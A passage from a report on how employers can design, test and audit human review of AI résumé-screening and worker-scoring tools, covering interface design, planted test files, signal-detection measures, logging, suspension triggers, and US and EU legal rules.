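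The same score also means different things from different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" answers, and it ranged from 53 to 73 across models. If a vendor changes the model in an update, an employer's cut-off of 60 can become stricter or more lenient without any visible change on the recruiter's screen. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés, but a recruiter who sees only one model's score would not see this disagreement.

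Colour-coded scores exaggerate small differences. If green starts at 70, applicants with 69 and 71 look like different kinds of candidate, though scoring them again might reverse their order. Letter grades have the same weakness. *Explained, yet misunderstood* describes a real vendor's dashboard on which the top candidate had an A despite a much lower skill match than the candidates ranked below. Nothing on the screen explained the grade or the sorting, so a recruiter couldn't tell whether the ranking was wrong.

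### The order of the list

Most lists start with the highest score, and people at the top get more attention partly because of their position. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports a test on a website where customers look for professionals to hire. The company randomised part of the order and found a large advantage for higher positions. The advantage was much smaller than the company had estimated from non-randomised lists, because those estimates also reflected the merits of the people ranked highly. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), users of a platform for short-term work were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the 16th recommendation than the first, but this gap may also partly reflect merit. Neither study involved recruiters, but there is little reason to think position doesn't affect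 them.

An employer can avoid most of this effect by giving recruiters the files in random order. Order can also influence the tool itself. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to compare two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If a tool compares applicants directly with each other, employers should ask the vendor whether the tool runs each comparison in both orders.

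### Stated uncertainty

Showing how confident the tool is may help correct false precision, but it also influences the reviewer. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people relied more on the AI and put in less mental effort when it displayed high confidence. The type of AI assistance made no significant difference to their accuracy.

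A prototype in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) uses uncertainty to direct the recruiter's attention instead. It ranks applicants by their expected position, allowing for uncertainty, and lists the people it is least sure about in a second table. The recruiter can change how many of them she sees. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends that a tool show a tie, ask for a missing fact or make no recommendation when it can't properly separate two people. Showing a tie is useful because the recruiter then knows that she has to make the choice herself.

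A score can be the same on every run and still be wrong. For example, if the parser drops a foreign diploma, the tool may give the same low score every time, with high confidence.

### Names and photos

Hiding names and photos, as Jobindex does, removes information that is irrelevant to the job and can trigger a recruiter's bias. Other clues to a candidate's demographic group remain, such as club memberships. Hiding names and photos also means that someone other than the recruiter has to compare selection rates between groups.

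The tool may still receive information that is hidden from the recruiter. Roy and colleagues added Indian surnames to résumés and found no significant overall difference between names associated with disadvantaged castes and other names. But one model scored two résumés that differed only in surname at 85 each, then at 55 and 78 after the same two qualifications were removed from both. A single pair can't show whether the surname or ordinary variation caused the gap. An employer can rule out a direct effect of names by removing them before the tool scores the file.

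### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations on 600 members of the public. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each right answer. An AI recommended an answer for every biography and was right about eight and wrong about six. Its errors followed gender stereotypes, as it mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

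The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first saw only the recommendations. The second also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the third saw the recommendations with highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns or "husband". The two kinds of highlights came from two models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so every group saw identical recommendations.

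| Highlighted words | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Related to the job | 56.9% |
| Associated with gender | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, so participants hardly improved on the AI, whether or not they saw explanations.

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article by Gallaga, reports that participants shown explanations with gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those shown job-related words. They also rated the AI less fair, at 2.5 out of 5 on average compared with 3.5. But they rejected more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones, and the proportion of good overrides did not improve, so the explanations changed how often people overrode the AI without helping them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

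Participants' errors were more evenly distributed between women and men when the explanations highlighted gendered words. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. The gap fell to 9.7 points with gendered highlights and grew with job-related ones. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that the gap changed because people made different kinds of errors. People also objected less to the same biased recommendations when the highlighted words looked relevant, which is a reason to be wary of reassuring explanations.

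The participants weren't recruiters, and the researchers chose biographies that were hard to classify. But HR managers have trouble with explanations too. In the German experiment in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, managers answered five factual questions about a dashboard. When it included a list of the ranking criteria, they rated it more highly but got about half a question fewer right on average. Showing which features had influenced the result helped only managers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, and that group had started from an unusually low score. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a small test in which 30 users' opinions of a job recommender barely changed when its explanations were nonsense.

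*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. A recruiter has to read the whole CV to check the claim "strong payroll background". If the software quotes and links to the line that mentions nine years in payroll, she can check it in seconds.

### Explanations written by language models

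Language models can write a fluent assessment of anyone, which makes their explanations easy to overrate. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models played an HR manager and wrote pros, cons and a recommendation for each candidate. None rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two gave everyone the same result.

Checklists are easier to verify, but a reviewer still has to verify them. Roy and colleagues asked models to mark whether each qualification was present. The models reliably detected added qualifications, but they detected the removal of required ones only 26% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. A recruiter should therefore be suspicious of a tick with no quotation from the CV beside it.

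A reviewer may not check the evidence behind an AI summary. One of the 22 US recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* put AI summaries of interviews into the candidate's file for the hiring manager, and said it was very uncommon for anyone to review the transcripts. A link to the evidence should open at the relevant passage, or busy reviewers won't use it.

AI reports can improve decisions when they give the reviewer new information. *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) describes an experiment in which some recruiters saw a report on an AI-led interview and others chose from résumés alone. The candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report passed a later blind interview substantially more often. The report added information that wasn't in the résumé. A résumé summary can't do that, and it may distort what the recruiter could read for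 herself.

### Slowing acceptance down

One recruiter in *Resume-ing Control* used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, and she could advance them "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. A button that accepts everyone at once makes it easier to advance applicants without checking them. In the example vacancy, one click would accept all 50 people on the shortlist, while removing the 20 unsuitable ones at 30 seconds each would take ten minutes.

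An employer can ask for software that makes accepting a recommendation take as many steps as overriding it, and that allows a decision only after the recruiter has opened the candidate's file. Bulk actions are harmless once she has made her decisions, for example when she sends invitations to the candidates she has chosen.

Cognitive forcing interrupts automatic acceptance of advice, for instance by making people commit to a view before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. They mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and there was a trade-off between how well people performed and how much they liked and trusted the system. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise notes that people in earlier research often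 found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

The measures don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three of the measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

They also take time. A 30-second wait before each decision would add an hour to a review of 120 files, and the recruiter could spend that hour answering email. Asking for her own judgement first makes better use of the time because it leaves a record. But an irritated recruiter can enter the same cursory answer for every file, so the employer should keep the form short and read some of the answers.

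### What the vendor controls and what the employer can change

Products differ, but the division is usually something like this.

| Element | Mostly up to the vendor | Mostly up to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Score or label | Model, decimal places, number of runs | Job criteria, cut-off, when recruiters may look at it |
| Order | Default sorting | Choosing another order, or handing out files at random |
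| Names and photos | Whether the software can hide them | Whether to hide them, and what the form asks for |
| Explanation | Content and links to the CV | Whether recruiters must check it |
| Accepting and overriding | Buttons and number of steps | Permissions, and a rule against bulk decisions |

In Privacy International's tests, the employer could set criteria, rejection thresholds and questions that disqualify applicants. Talenteria also lets some customers use their own OpenAI account and choose among the supported models.

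Employers can misuse these settings. The researchers set up a disqualifying question that asked which programming languages the applicant knew, with five expected answers. An applicant who listed C++, Python, JavaScript and several others got one star out of four, partly for not mentioning Java and C#. Talenteria replied that such questions are for strict requirements, such as a licence, but the trial's setup page had not explained this.

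If the software can't hide the score, an assistant can export the CVs, number them at random and give the recruiter a spreadsheet to record her decisions in. This is clumsy, but it needs no help from the vendor.

### One applicant on two screens

Suppose the recruiter is looking at the payroll specialist from the example vacancy, who has nine years' experience and a five-year gap. The tool ranked this candidate 180th of 400.

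On a score-first screen, applicants appear in order of score, 25 to a page, so this applicant is on page eight. Her row shows her name, a photo, a red dot, the score 41.7 and the words "Lacks recent payroll experience". That is true, but the row leaves out the nine years and her course on current tax rules. The recruiter can select the whole page with one box and reject everyone on it with one button. To invite this applicant, the recruiter would have to open the record, choose "override", pick a reason from a menu and wait for her own manager's approval.

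On a CV-first screen, the same applicant is file 63 of 120, shown in random order without names, photos or scores. Her CV fills the left side, and the advert's three requirements are on the right. Beside two of them, the software quotes the lines about her payroll work and the program she used. Beside the third, "current tax rules", it shows "not found, please check". The recruiter finds the tax course at the bottom of the CV, clicks "invite" and writes one sentence, following the same steps a rejection would require.

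The software shows the tool's rank only at this point, along with a range of 38 to 45 from five runs and a note that the score favours jobs held in the last five years. The recruiter keeps her decision, and the software saves it with the time and her reason.

The reviewer needs over three minutes to read a file and write a reason on the CV-first screen, while on the score-first screen she can reject 25 people in a second or two. The CV-first screen also helps only applicants whose files reach it, and the payroll specialist's file reached it only because it was in the random sample.

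## Testing whether the review works

A recruiter with a clear interface, enough time and the authority to overrule the tool can still let most of its mistakes through. To find out whether this is happening, the employer needs cases where it already knows whether the tool was right. Most employers have only the override rate, the share of recommendations that recruiters reject, which software can calculate without anyone knowing which recommendations were wrong.

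### What an override rate can show

From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a questionnaire, and the profile determined what help a centre could offer. Officials could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, one of the lowest override rates on record. The government ended the scheme in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

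The officials may well have merely confirmed what the software had decided, because they lacked time or feared having to justify a change to a superior. But careful officials would also have left nearly every profile alone if the software had been right 99.5% of the time.

A low override rate is more informative once someone has estimated how often the tool is wrong, because each override can correct at most one error. If the Polish software had misclassified 10% of people and officials changed 1% of the profiles, they would have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. On the shortlist in the example vacancy, 20 of the 50 recommendations are wrong, so a recruiter who overrides five catches a quarter of the errors at best. A high override rate doesn't guarantee that she catches the errors, since she may be overriding correct recommendations.

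### Putting known answers in the queue

A better test mixes files with known right and wrong recommendations into the recruiter's normal work. The employer can invent the CVs or alter old ones until nobody could recognise the applicant. Two experienced people who haven't seen any scores independently judge each file against the job advert, and the employer keeps only the files they agree on. This removes borderline cases, so the test is somewhat easier than real reviewing.

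Half of the files then get a correct recommendation and the rest get a wrong one. The wrong recommendations should include both kinds of error, such as a high score for someone without a required licence and a low score for a qualified applicant whose diploma is missing from the parsed record. If all the errors were undeserved high scores, a recruiter could do well on the test just by being strict.

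Researchers who plant errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers have met problems that an employer would face too. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) were so basic that the AI models found them easily, and the benchmark no longer separated good reviewers from bad. The researchers made harder errors by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In a CV, too, a missing qualification is harder to notice than a false one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that included a clean copy of every paper, to count false alarms, and graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. For a job that requires a licence, recommending an applicant with no licence would be a blatant error, recommending one with an expired licence a clear error, and recommending one with a licence for a different class of work a subtle error.

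The test files should also be rare enough that recruiters don't start looking for them. A busy recruiter handles 13 vacancies, so 40 test files come to about three per vacancy. Reviewing all 40 takes two hours at three minutes each.

Files placed directly in the recruiter's queue test only the recruiter. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight also depends on which outputs reach reviewers. In the example vacancy, a suitable applicant below the cut-off has a one in five chance of being in the random sample. If the recruiter recognises 70% of the suitable applicants in that sample, the process finds only 14% of all those below the cut-off (0.2 × 0.7). The employer can test the whole process by submitting a few invented applications through the ordinary form and checking which ones reach the interview list. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*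 (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies, the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

### Three reviewers

Three recruiters each receive 20 wrong and 20 right recommendations.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 15% | 0.44 |
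| B | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 50% | 1.05 |
| C | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 |

B and C both override half of all files, but only B overrides wrong recommendations more often than right ones, while C does no better than chance.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs among acceptable ones. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used it to study how well people check information an AI has extracted, a task similar to comparing a parsed record with a CV.

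The theory assumes that every file gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap because some wrong recommendations look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer overrides whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version of the theory, in which both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width and d′ is measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

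The calculation needs only two shares:

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and any spreadsheet can compute it. A share of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.524 and 30% gives −0.524. B's sensitivity is therefore 0.524 − (−0.524), or 1.05. A's shares are 20% and 10%, so A's sensitivity is −0.842 − (−1.282), or 0.44. A share of 0% or 100% would make the result infinite, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each count of overrides and 1 to each total number of files.

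A mainly needs help recognising errors, perhaps an hour with the hiring manager. If she lowered her threshold until she overrode half of all files, but was no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, she would override about 12 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones, and would still be well behind B. An employer who saw only that she overrides little might encourage her to override more, which is why it helps to separate sensitivity from the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy and rates of agreement with an AI don't show where its users have set their threshold.

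*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests that a reviewer may miss an error because the necessary information isn't on the screen, because she doesn't notice it, or because she misreads it. If B and C both overlook missing diplomas, then before sending anyone on a course, the employer should check whether the software shows them the original CV.

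### The right threshold depends on the pile

The best threshold depends on how accurate the person is relative to the AI. Berger and colleagues find that a neutral threshold works best when the two are about equally accurate, and that people should accept more advice when the AI is more accurate.

Going by her results, B would remove 14 of the 20 unsuitable people on the example vacancy's shortlist, but also 9 of the 30 suitable ones by mistake. The share of suitable people among those she passes on would still improve from 60% to 78%.

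The same threshold would work badly below the cut-off. Of the 70 files in the random sample, about 68 belong to unsuitable people, and B would invite 30% of them, or about 20, to find one or two suitable people. If she became strict enough to invite only 5% of the unsuitable people, she would recognise just 28% of the suitable ones. A d′ of about 1 is useful on a shortlist where 40% of the recommendations are wrong, but it is too low for finding a handful of good people among hundreds of rejected ones. Some errors are much easier to see than others. For example, a recruiter who compares the parsed record with the CV may catch nearly every dropped diploma. The employer should therefore calculate the results separately for each kind of error, where there are enough cases to do so.

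### What 20 files leave open

B overrode 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, or 70%. With so few files, the 95% interval for her true rate runs from roughly 48% to 85%. Her rate of mistaken overrides, 6 of 20, could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Her d′ could be between 0.2 and 1.9, and C's between −0.8 and 0.8. The gap between B and C falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, even though it looks clear in the table.

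Testing B on more files narrows the interval, but slowly. If she overrode 70 of 100 wrong recommendations, the interval would be 60% to 78%. A test with 100 wrong and 100 right recommendations would take her ten hours.

Testing a team as a whole takes fewer files per reviewer than testing each reviewer individually. Five recruiters with 40 files each can produce 100 decisions on wrong recommendations and 100 on right ones, enough for a fair idea of how well the team's review works. The recruiters shouldn't all get the same files, or one oddly written CV will count five times. The team's result may hide one very weak reviewer, but 40 files are too few to identify that person reliably anyway.

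If the software saves each recruiter's judgement before showing the score, the employer can use the same files to calculate d′ twice, once for the first judgements and once for the final decisions. If the second figure is lower, seeing the score has made recruiters worse at catching the tool's errors, and the employer should consider hiding the score.

### Being fair to the people in the test

Secretly adding test files to the queue would deceive the employer's own staff. The employer can avoid most of the deception by telling recruiters in advance that the queue includes tests, what the tests are for and who will see the results, without saying which files are tests. Recruiters may then read more carefully. This is a benefit if the tests continue all year, but a single announced test will show recruiters at their best.

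The records used in such a test also place recruiters under close surveillance, since they show when a recruiter opened each file, how long she looked at it and how often she was wrong. Data-protection law covers recruiters as well as applicants, and in Germany, for example, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. If an employer used an AI system to rate recruiters from these logs, that system would also be high-risk and carry its own oversight duties.

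The wide intervals are a good reason not to use the results to discipline anyone. An employer that ranked its recruiters on 20 wrong recommendations each would largely be rewarding and punishing luck. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and ensuring that overrides don't hurt their careers when a company measures throughput. The test files work well for this training. After each round, recruiters can review the errors they missed, and the employer can replace the files they have seen.

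An invented candidate must not take a real applicant's place on the interview list, so the software has to remove test files before invitations go out and before anyone calculates selection rates. Hiring managers will also quickly lose patience if they prepare for interviews with invented candidates.

### Patterns across many decisions

A reviewer who judges every case perfectly still can't see what the tool does across thousands of cases. The Stanford study of one vendor's tool covered 3.4 million people in 11 industry sectors. Many Black and Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool recommended their group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group, which is below the threshold in the US four-fifths rule. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward, according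 to Stanford HAI.

Because pooling all positions hid the disparity, a reassuring ratio across all of a vendor's customers proves little. But if an employer checks each vacancy separately, chance can make a fair tool look biased when the vacancy is small. Suppose a tool treats two groups of 200 applicants each alike and places 50 people in total above the cut-off. By chance alone, one group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the other's about 45% of the time. If the employer combines ten such vacancies, this will happen less than 1% of the time. The employer should therefore combine vacancies for similar jobs, but analyse different kinds of work, such as warehouse and finance jobs, separately. Chance matters less in the Stanford data, where positions had about 2,400 applications on average, though the figures for a small group are based on far fewer. The Jobindex ratios in Denmark also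 became meaningful only over thousands of jobs.

An employer sees only its own applications, so even perfect statistics won't show it whether the same people are also being rejected elsewhere. In the Stanford study, 10% of the people who applied for four positions screened by the vendor were rejected from all of them. Four employers deciding independently would produce the same figure if each rejected 56% of applicants (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10), so 10% alone doesn't show a problem. The study does suggest one, because total rejection was more common than it would have been if the decisions were independent. The vendor, a regulator or outside researchers have to make this comparison, though an employer can ask the vendor for the figure.

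Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight, in which somebody watches aggregated data over days or weeks and can have the system changed, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. One person may do several of these jobs, but the employer has to assign each job to a named person. When they applied their framework to a hiring case, they found a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each leave the work to the other.

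The employer can also test the review by tracking what happens to people after the decision. It can compare how candidates recommended by the tool and candidates added by a recruiter do at interview, as long as the interviewers don't know who is in which group. If the added candidates do as well as the others, the overrides were probably sound. Job performance is more informative, but the results take months to arrive and depend on managers' ratings, which have their own biases. Neither comparison covers people who weren't invited to interview, so tracking outcomes can't replace sampling below the cut-off.

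### What to log and when to suspend the tool

The AI Act requires employers to keep the system's automatic logs, but these may contain little about what the reviewer did. A useful record for each application would include the following.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The CV, the parsed record, the score, the model version and the cut-off | Whether an error began with the input, the model or a setting |
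| Who opened the file, when and for how long | Whether anybody could have reviewed it properly |
| The judgement before the score, the final decision and the reason | Whether the score changed the decision, and for better or worse |
| Whether the file came from the shortlist, the random sample or a search | How often the tool is wrong above and below the cut-off |
| Interview result and, for those hired, later performance | Whether overrides led to good hires |
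| Group membership, stored separately with restricted access | Selection-rate ratios |

Logs change nothing unless someone has to act on them. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. An employer should set the triggers before it sees the figures, because during a busy recruiting season it will always be easy to find a reason to delay. These triggers would be reasonable for vacancies like the one in the example.

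| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The parser drops the same kind of information from several records | Stop automatic rejections at once and reopen the affected files |
| Five or more suitable people in a sample of 70 from below the cut-off | Suspend the cut-off for this kind of job |
| A selection-rate ratio below 0.8 across ten similar vacancies | Suspend the tool for these jobs and look for the cause |
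| The same application scores above the cut-off on one run and below it on another | Send everyone in that range to a person |
| The vendor replaces the scoring model | Run old applications and test files through it before using it again |
| The team overrides wrong recommendations no more often than right ones | Hide the scores, and stop citing the review as a safeguard |

The figure is five because the recruiter would find five or more of the missed people only about 3% of the time if the tool had missed just 10, as in the example. Finding that many therefore suggests that the tool has missed many more than 10.

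Suspension can be partial. In a medical example, Gaube and colleagues describe a clinical lead who suspends an AI tool only for the conditions it handles badly and reports the problem to the vendor. An employer could similarly suspend a tool for nursing vacancies and keep using it for drivers. The people who can suspend the tool need a plan for the applications that pile up, or they will hesitate to suspend it.

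### Ben Green's case against assuming that oversight works

All of this testing takes place once the tool is in use, which Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks is too late. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Most of the evidence he reviewed suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.

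He argues that human oversight that doesn't work not only wastes effort but can also make flawed tools more common. A rule that allows a risky tool on condition that a person checks it gives an agency permission to adopt the tool and the public a false sense of security. When the tool then does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

Green would let agencies use an algorithm only after two stages. First, the agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Green would reject a tool that violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, whatever human checks were in place.

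The value of review depends largely on whether promising it changes which tools get adopted. If an employer would buy the ranking software anyway, a reviewer like B makes things better, and even A does a little good. But if a works council agreed to the software only because "a recruiter checks every recommendation", and the recruiter turns out to be like C, the applicants would have been better off without the promise. A safeguard has a downside if people accept more risk because of it, as Green would presumably reply to Corrêa and colleagues, who think an extra safeguard is better than none.

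One reply is that the evidence is less bleak than he suggests. Sterz and colleagues describe research on human oversight as mixed, and cite work in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they could choose only from options the system proposed. A general verdict on oversight therefore can't establish whether a particular arrangement works. This is a fair correction, but it hardly helps an employer that has never tested its own arrangement.

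Another reply concerns Green's definition of human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific output. Gaube and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the work of people who watch trends and can have a model retrained or withdrawn. Under their definition, some of what Green proposes as an alternative to human oversight is a form of it. The disagreement is partly about words, and both sides agree that appointing a reviewer isn't enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, also warns that adding a person to a process doesn't in itself lead to better outcomes and shouldn't serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

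In recruiting, an employer can come fairly close to proving that oversight works before putting it in place. It can run the tool on vacancies it has already filled, where the scores no longer affect anyone, and have recruiters judge the files with and without the scores. If recruiters do no better with the tool, there is little reason to buy it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were only slightly more accurate with the 85% tool than without one, which would be a weak reason to adopt that combination. The trial's results go out of date when the vendor changes the model, so the approval should lapse then too.

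Green's second stage is harder to apply to private employers. He writes about governments, which answer to voters, although he says much of his analysis also applies elsewhere. The public has no vote on a private employer's software, and the nearest equivalent is probably a works council that sees the test results before agreeing to the software and has someone who can explain results such as a d′ of 0.44.

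### Colorado's presumption

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution before it uses a tool. Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places a lighter burden on employers after they start using one. The law covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" a decision such as whom to hire, so an employer might say that its recruiters look at the score but decide for themselves.

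The rules that the Colorado attorney general adopted in November 2026 make that claim harder to sustain. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rule's example, a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews everyone and also sees the scores can probably rebut it if there is evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on the list can't.

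The reasoning is sensible, since the employer holds the records and a rejected applicant has none. But the presumption only settles whether the law covers the tool, not whether anybody discriminated. The list of evidence also says that an employer may point to a decision that was inconsistent with the tool's output. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows that reviewers sometimes override the tool, but not that they do so when it is wrong. Reviewer C could supply it as easily as reviewer B.

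California's rules apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. They don't apply to a business if a reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

Business groups think Colorado goes too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption and give companies at least twelve months after the final rules are published. Staney reported in early December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, and that a court had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies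 get 60 days to correct a violation.

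## Reviewing performance scores, discipline and dismissal

A manager who doubts a worker's performance score can ask the worker about it, so managers reviewing scores are more likely to find out what happened than people reviewing hiring recommendations.

### How review at work differs from hiring

A recruiter usually judges an application once, while a warehouse system can score the same person every shift. The extra data should improve judgements, but frequent scoring also creates more chances of wrongly flagging a worker.

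Suppose a warehouse flags any picker (a worker who collects ordered items from the shelves) who falls below 90% of target in a shift. One picker averages exactly 100%, and her results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. She falls below 90% in 2.3% of shifts. Over 20 shifts, about a month, she has a 37% chance of at least one flag, and over 120 shifts, about six months, she has a 52% chance of three or more. If three flags in six months led to a formal warning, about half of the pickers like her would get one. The reviewer has to look at all her shifts together, because checking each flag separately would only confirm that she picked slowly that day.

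A better alarm would use weekly averages. If shifts vary independently, this picker's average over five shifts would almost never fall below 90%, while someone whose true pace had dropped to 85% would still trigger the alarm in about 99% of weeks.

A manager who knows a worker can interpret her score better, but he also has an opinion of her, and if he already wants to dismiss her, he can cite a low score as a respectable reason. He can write down his own assessment of each team member before opening the monthly ranking, but this works less well than hiding scores from a recruiter because he has probably seen the daily figures.

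A team leader's employer may judge him by his team's scores. In a team of ten where nine people reach 98% of target and one reaches 82%, the average is 96.4%. If the slowest person leaves and the others carry on as before, it rises to 98%. A leader who has to reach 97% would benefit from her departure, whatever the cause of her low score. If the cause was equipment he should have replaced, he also has a reason not to identify that cause. Someone outside the team should therefore review any score that could lead to discipline.

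### One shift at 82% of target

A picker works an eight-hour shift with a target of 100 items an hour, or 800 in total. She picks 656, which is 82% of the target, and the system flags her. Her scanner was out of service for 72 minutes, 15% of the shift.

The team leader first checks whether anyone else used her login and whether the software counted her breaks as working time. He should also get the scanner's fault log from whoever maintains the equipment, because the productivity record shows only a 72-minute gap, which would look the same if she had walked off. Excluding those 72 minutes, she had 6.8 hours to work, so the target falls to 680 items and her result rises to 96.5%.

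The right way to correct her score of 82% is to divide it by the share of the shift she could work, 85%, which gives about 96%. Adding the missing 15 points gives 97%, which is close here, but adding can produce a larger error. For a picker at 50% whose scanner was out for 40% of the shift, adding gives 90%, while the correct figure is 83%.

Next he looks for causes the system doesn't record, such as a blocked aisle or a run of heavy items. If colleagues in the same aisle also slowed down, she probably isn't the cause. Leaving out some causes is unlawful as well as unfair. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo's system reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

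Then he hears the worker before he makes up his mind. He should give her the figures in advance, with enough time to check them. Her answer may help her case, for example if she mentions two hours with bulky goods, for which a fair pace is 70 items an hour. It may also hurt her case, for example if she says that she borrowed a spare scanner for half of the outage and so lost only 36 minutes.

| What the team leader takes into account | Items expected | Result for 656 items |
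|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the score | 800 | 82.0% |
| Scanner out for 72 minutes | 680 | 96.5% |
| Scanner out, but a spare for half of that time | 740 | 88.6% |
| Scanner out for 72 minutes, and two hours with bulky goods | 620 | 105.8% |

Adjusting for the borrowed scanner would put her back below the 90% threshold, while adjusting for the bulky goods would put her above target. The productivity record includes neither fact, so a reviewer who never spoke to her could rate her performance too high or too low.

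If she used no spare scanner and handled ordinary goods, her 96.5% is within the normal variation between shifts, and the team leader has no reason to act. He should still correct the record, because a flag he ignores stays in the file, and another manager may count it towards a warning months later. He should also find out who else used a faulty scanner that day, because the same correction applies to them.

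If 88.6% were the right figure, one such shift would justify a conversation and perhaps some coaching. Dismissal would require a pattern over many shifts, and the person deciding would have to check the earlier flags too, since each may contain an uncorrected error.

Finally, he gives reasons specific enough for the worker to dispute. "Performance below expectations" is too vague. A useful note would read: "Maintenance log shows scanner out from 10:10 to 11:22. Result for the remaining time 96.5%. Flag removed, no action." If he decides against her, the note should also record what she said and why it didn't change his mind. The good reasons for departing from a score are the same as in hiring.

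A review like this might take half an hour. In a warehouse with 40 pickers who each average 100%, the shift-by-shift alarm would produce about 18 flags a month by chance alone, which would take nine hours to review. An employer that can't spare those hours should change the alarm before shortening the reviews.

### Four drivers and a team in Kraków

Uber said that people reviewed drivers' cases before it dismissed the drivers, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked for proof. On 4 April 2023, the court decided three related cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the non-profit Worker Info Exchange brought the appeal in support of drivers, and the main dismissal case concerned three drivers in the UK and one in Portugal.

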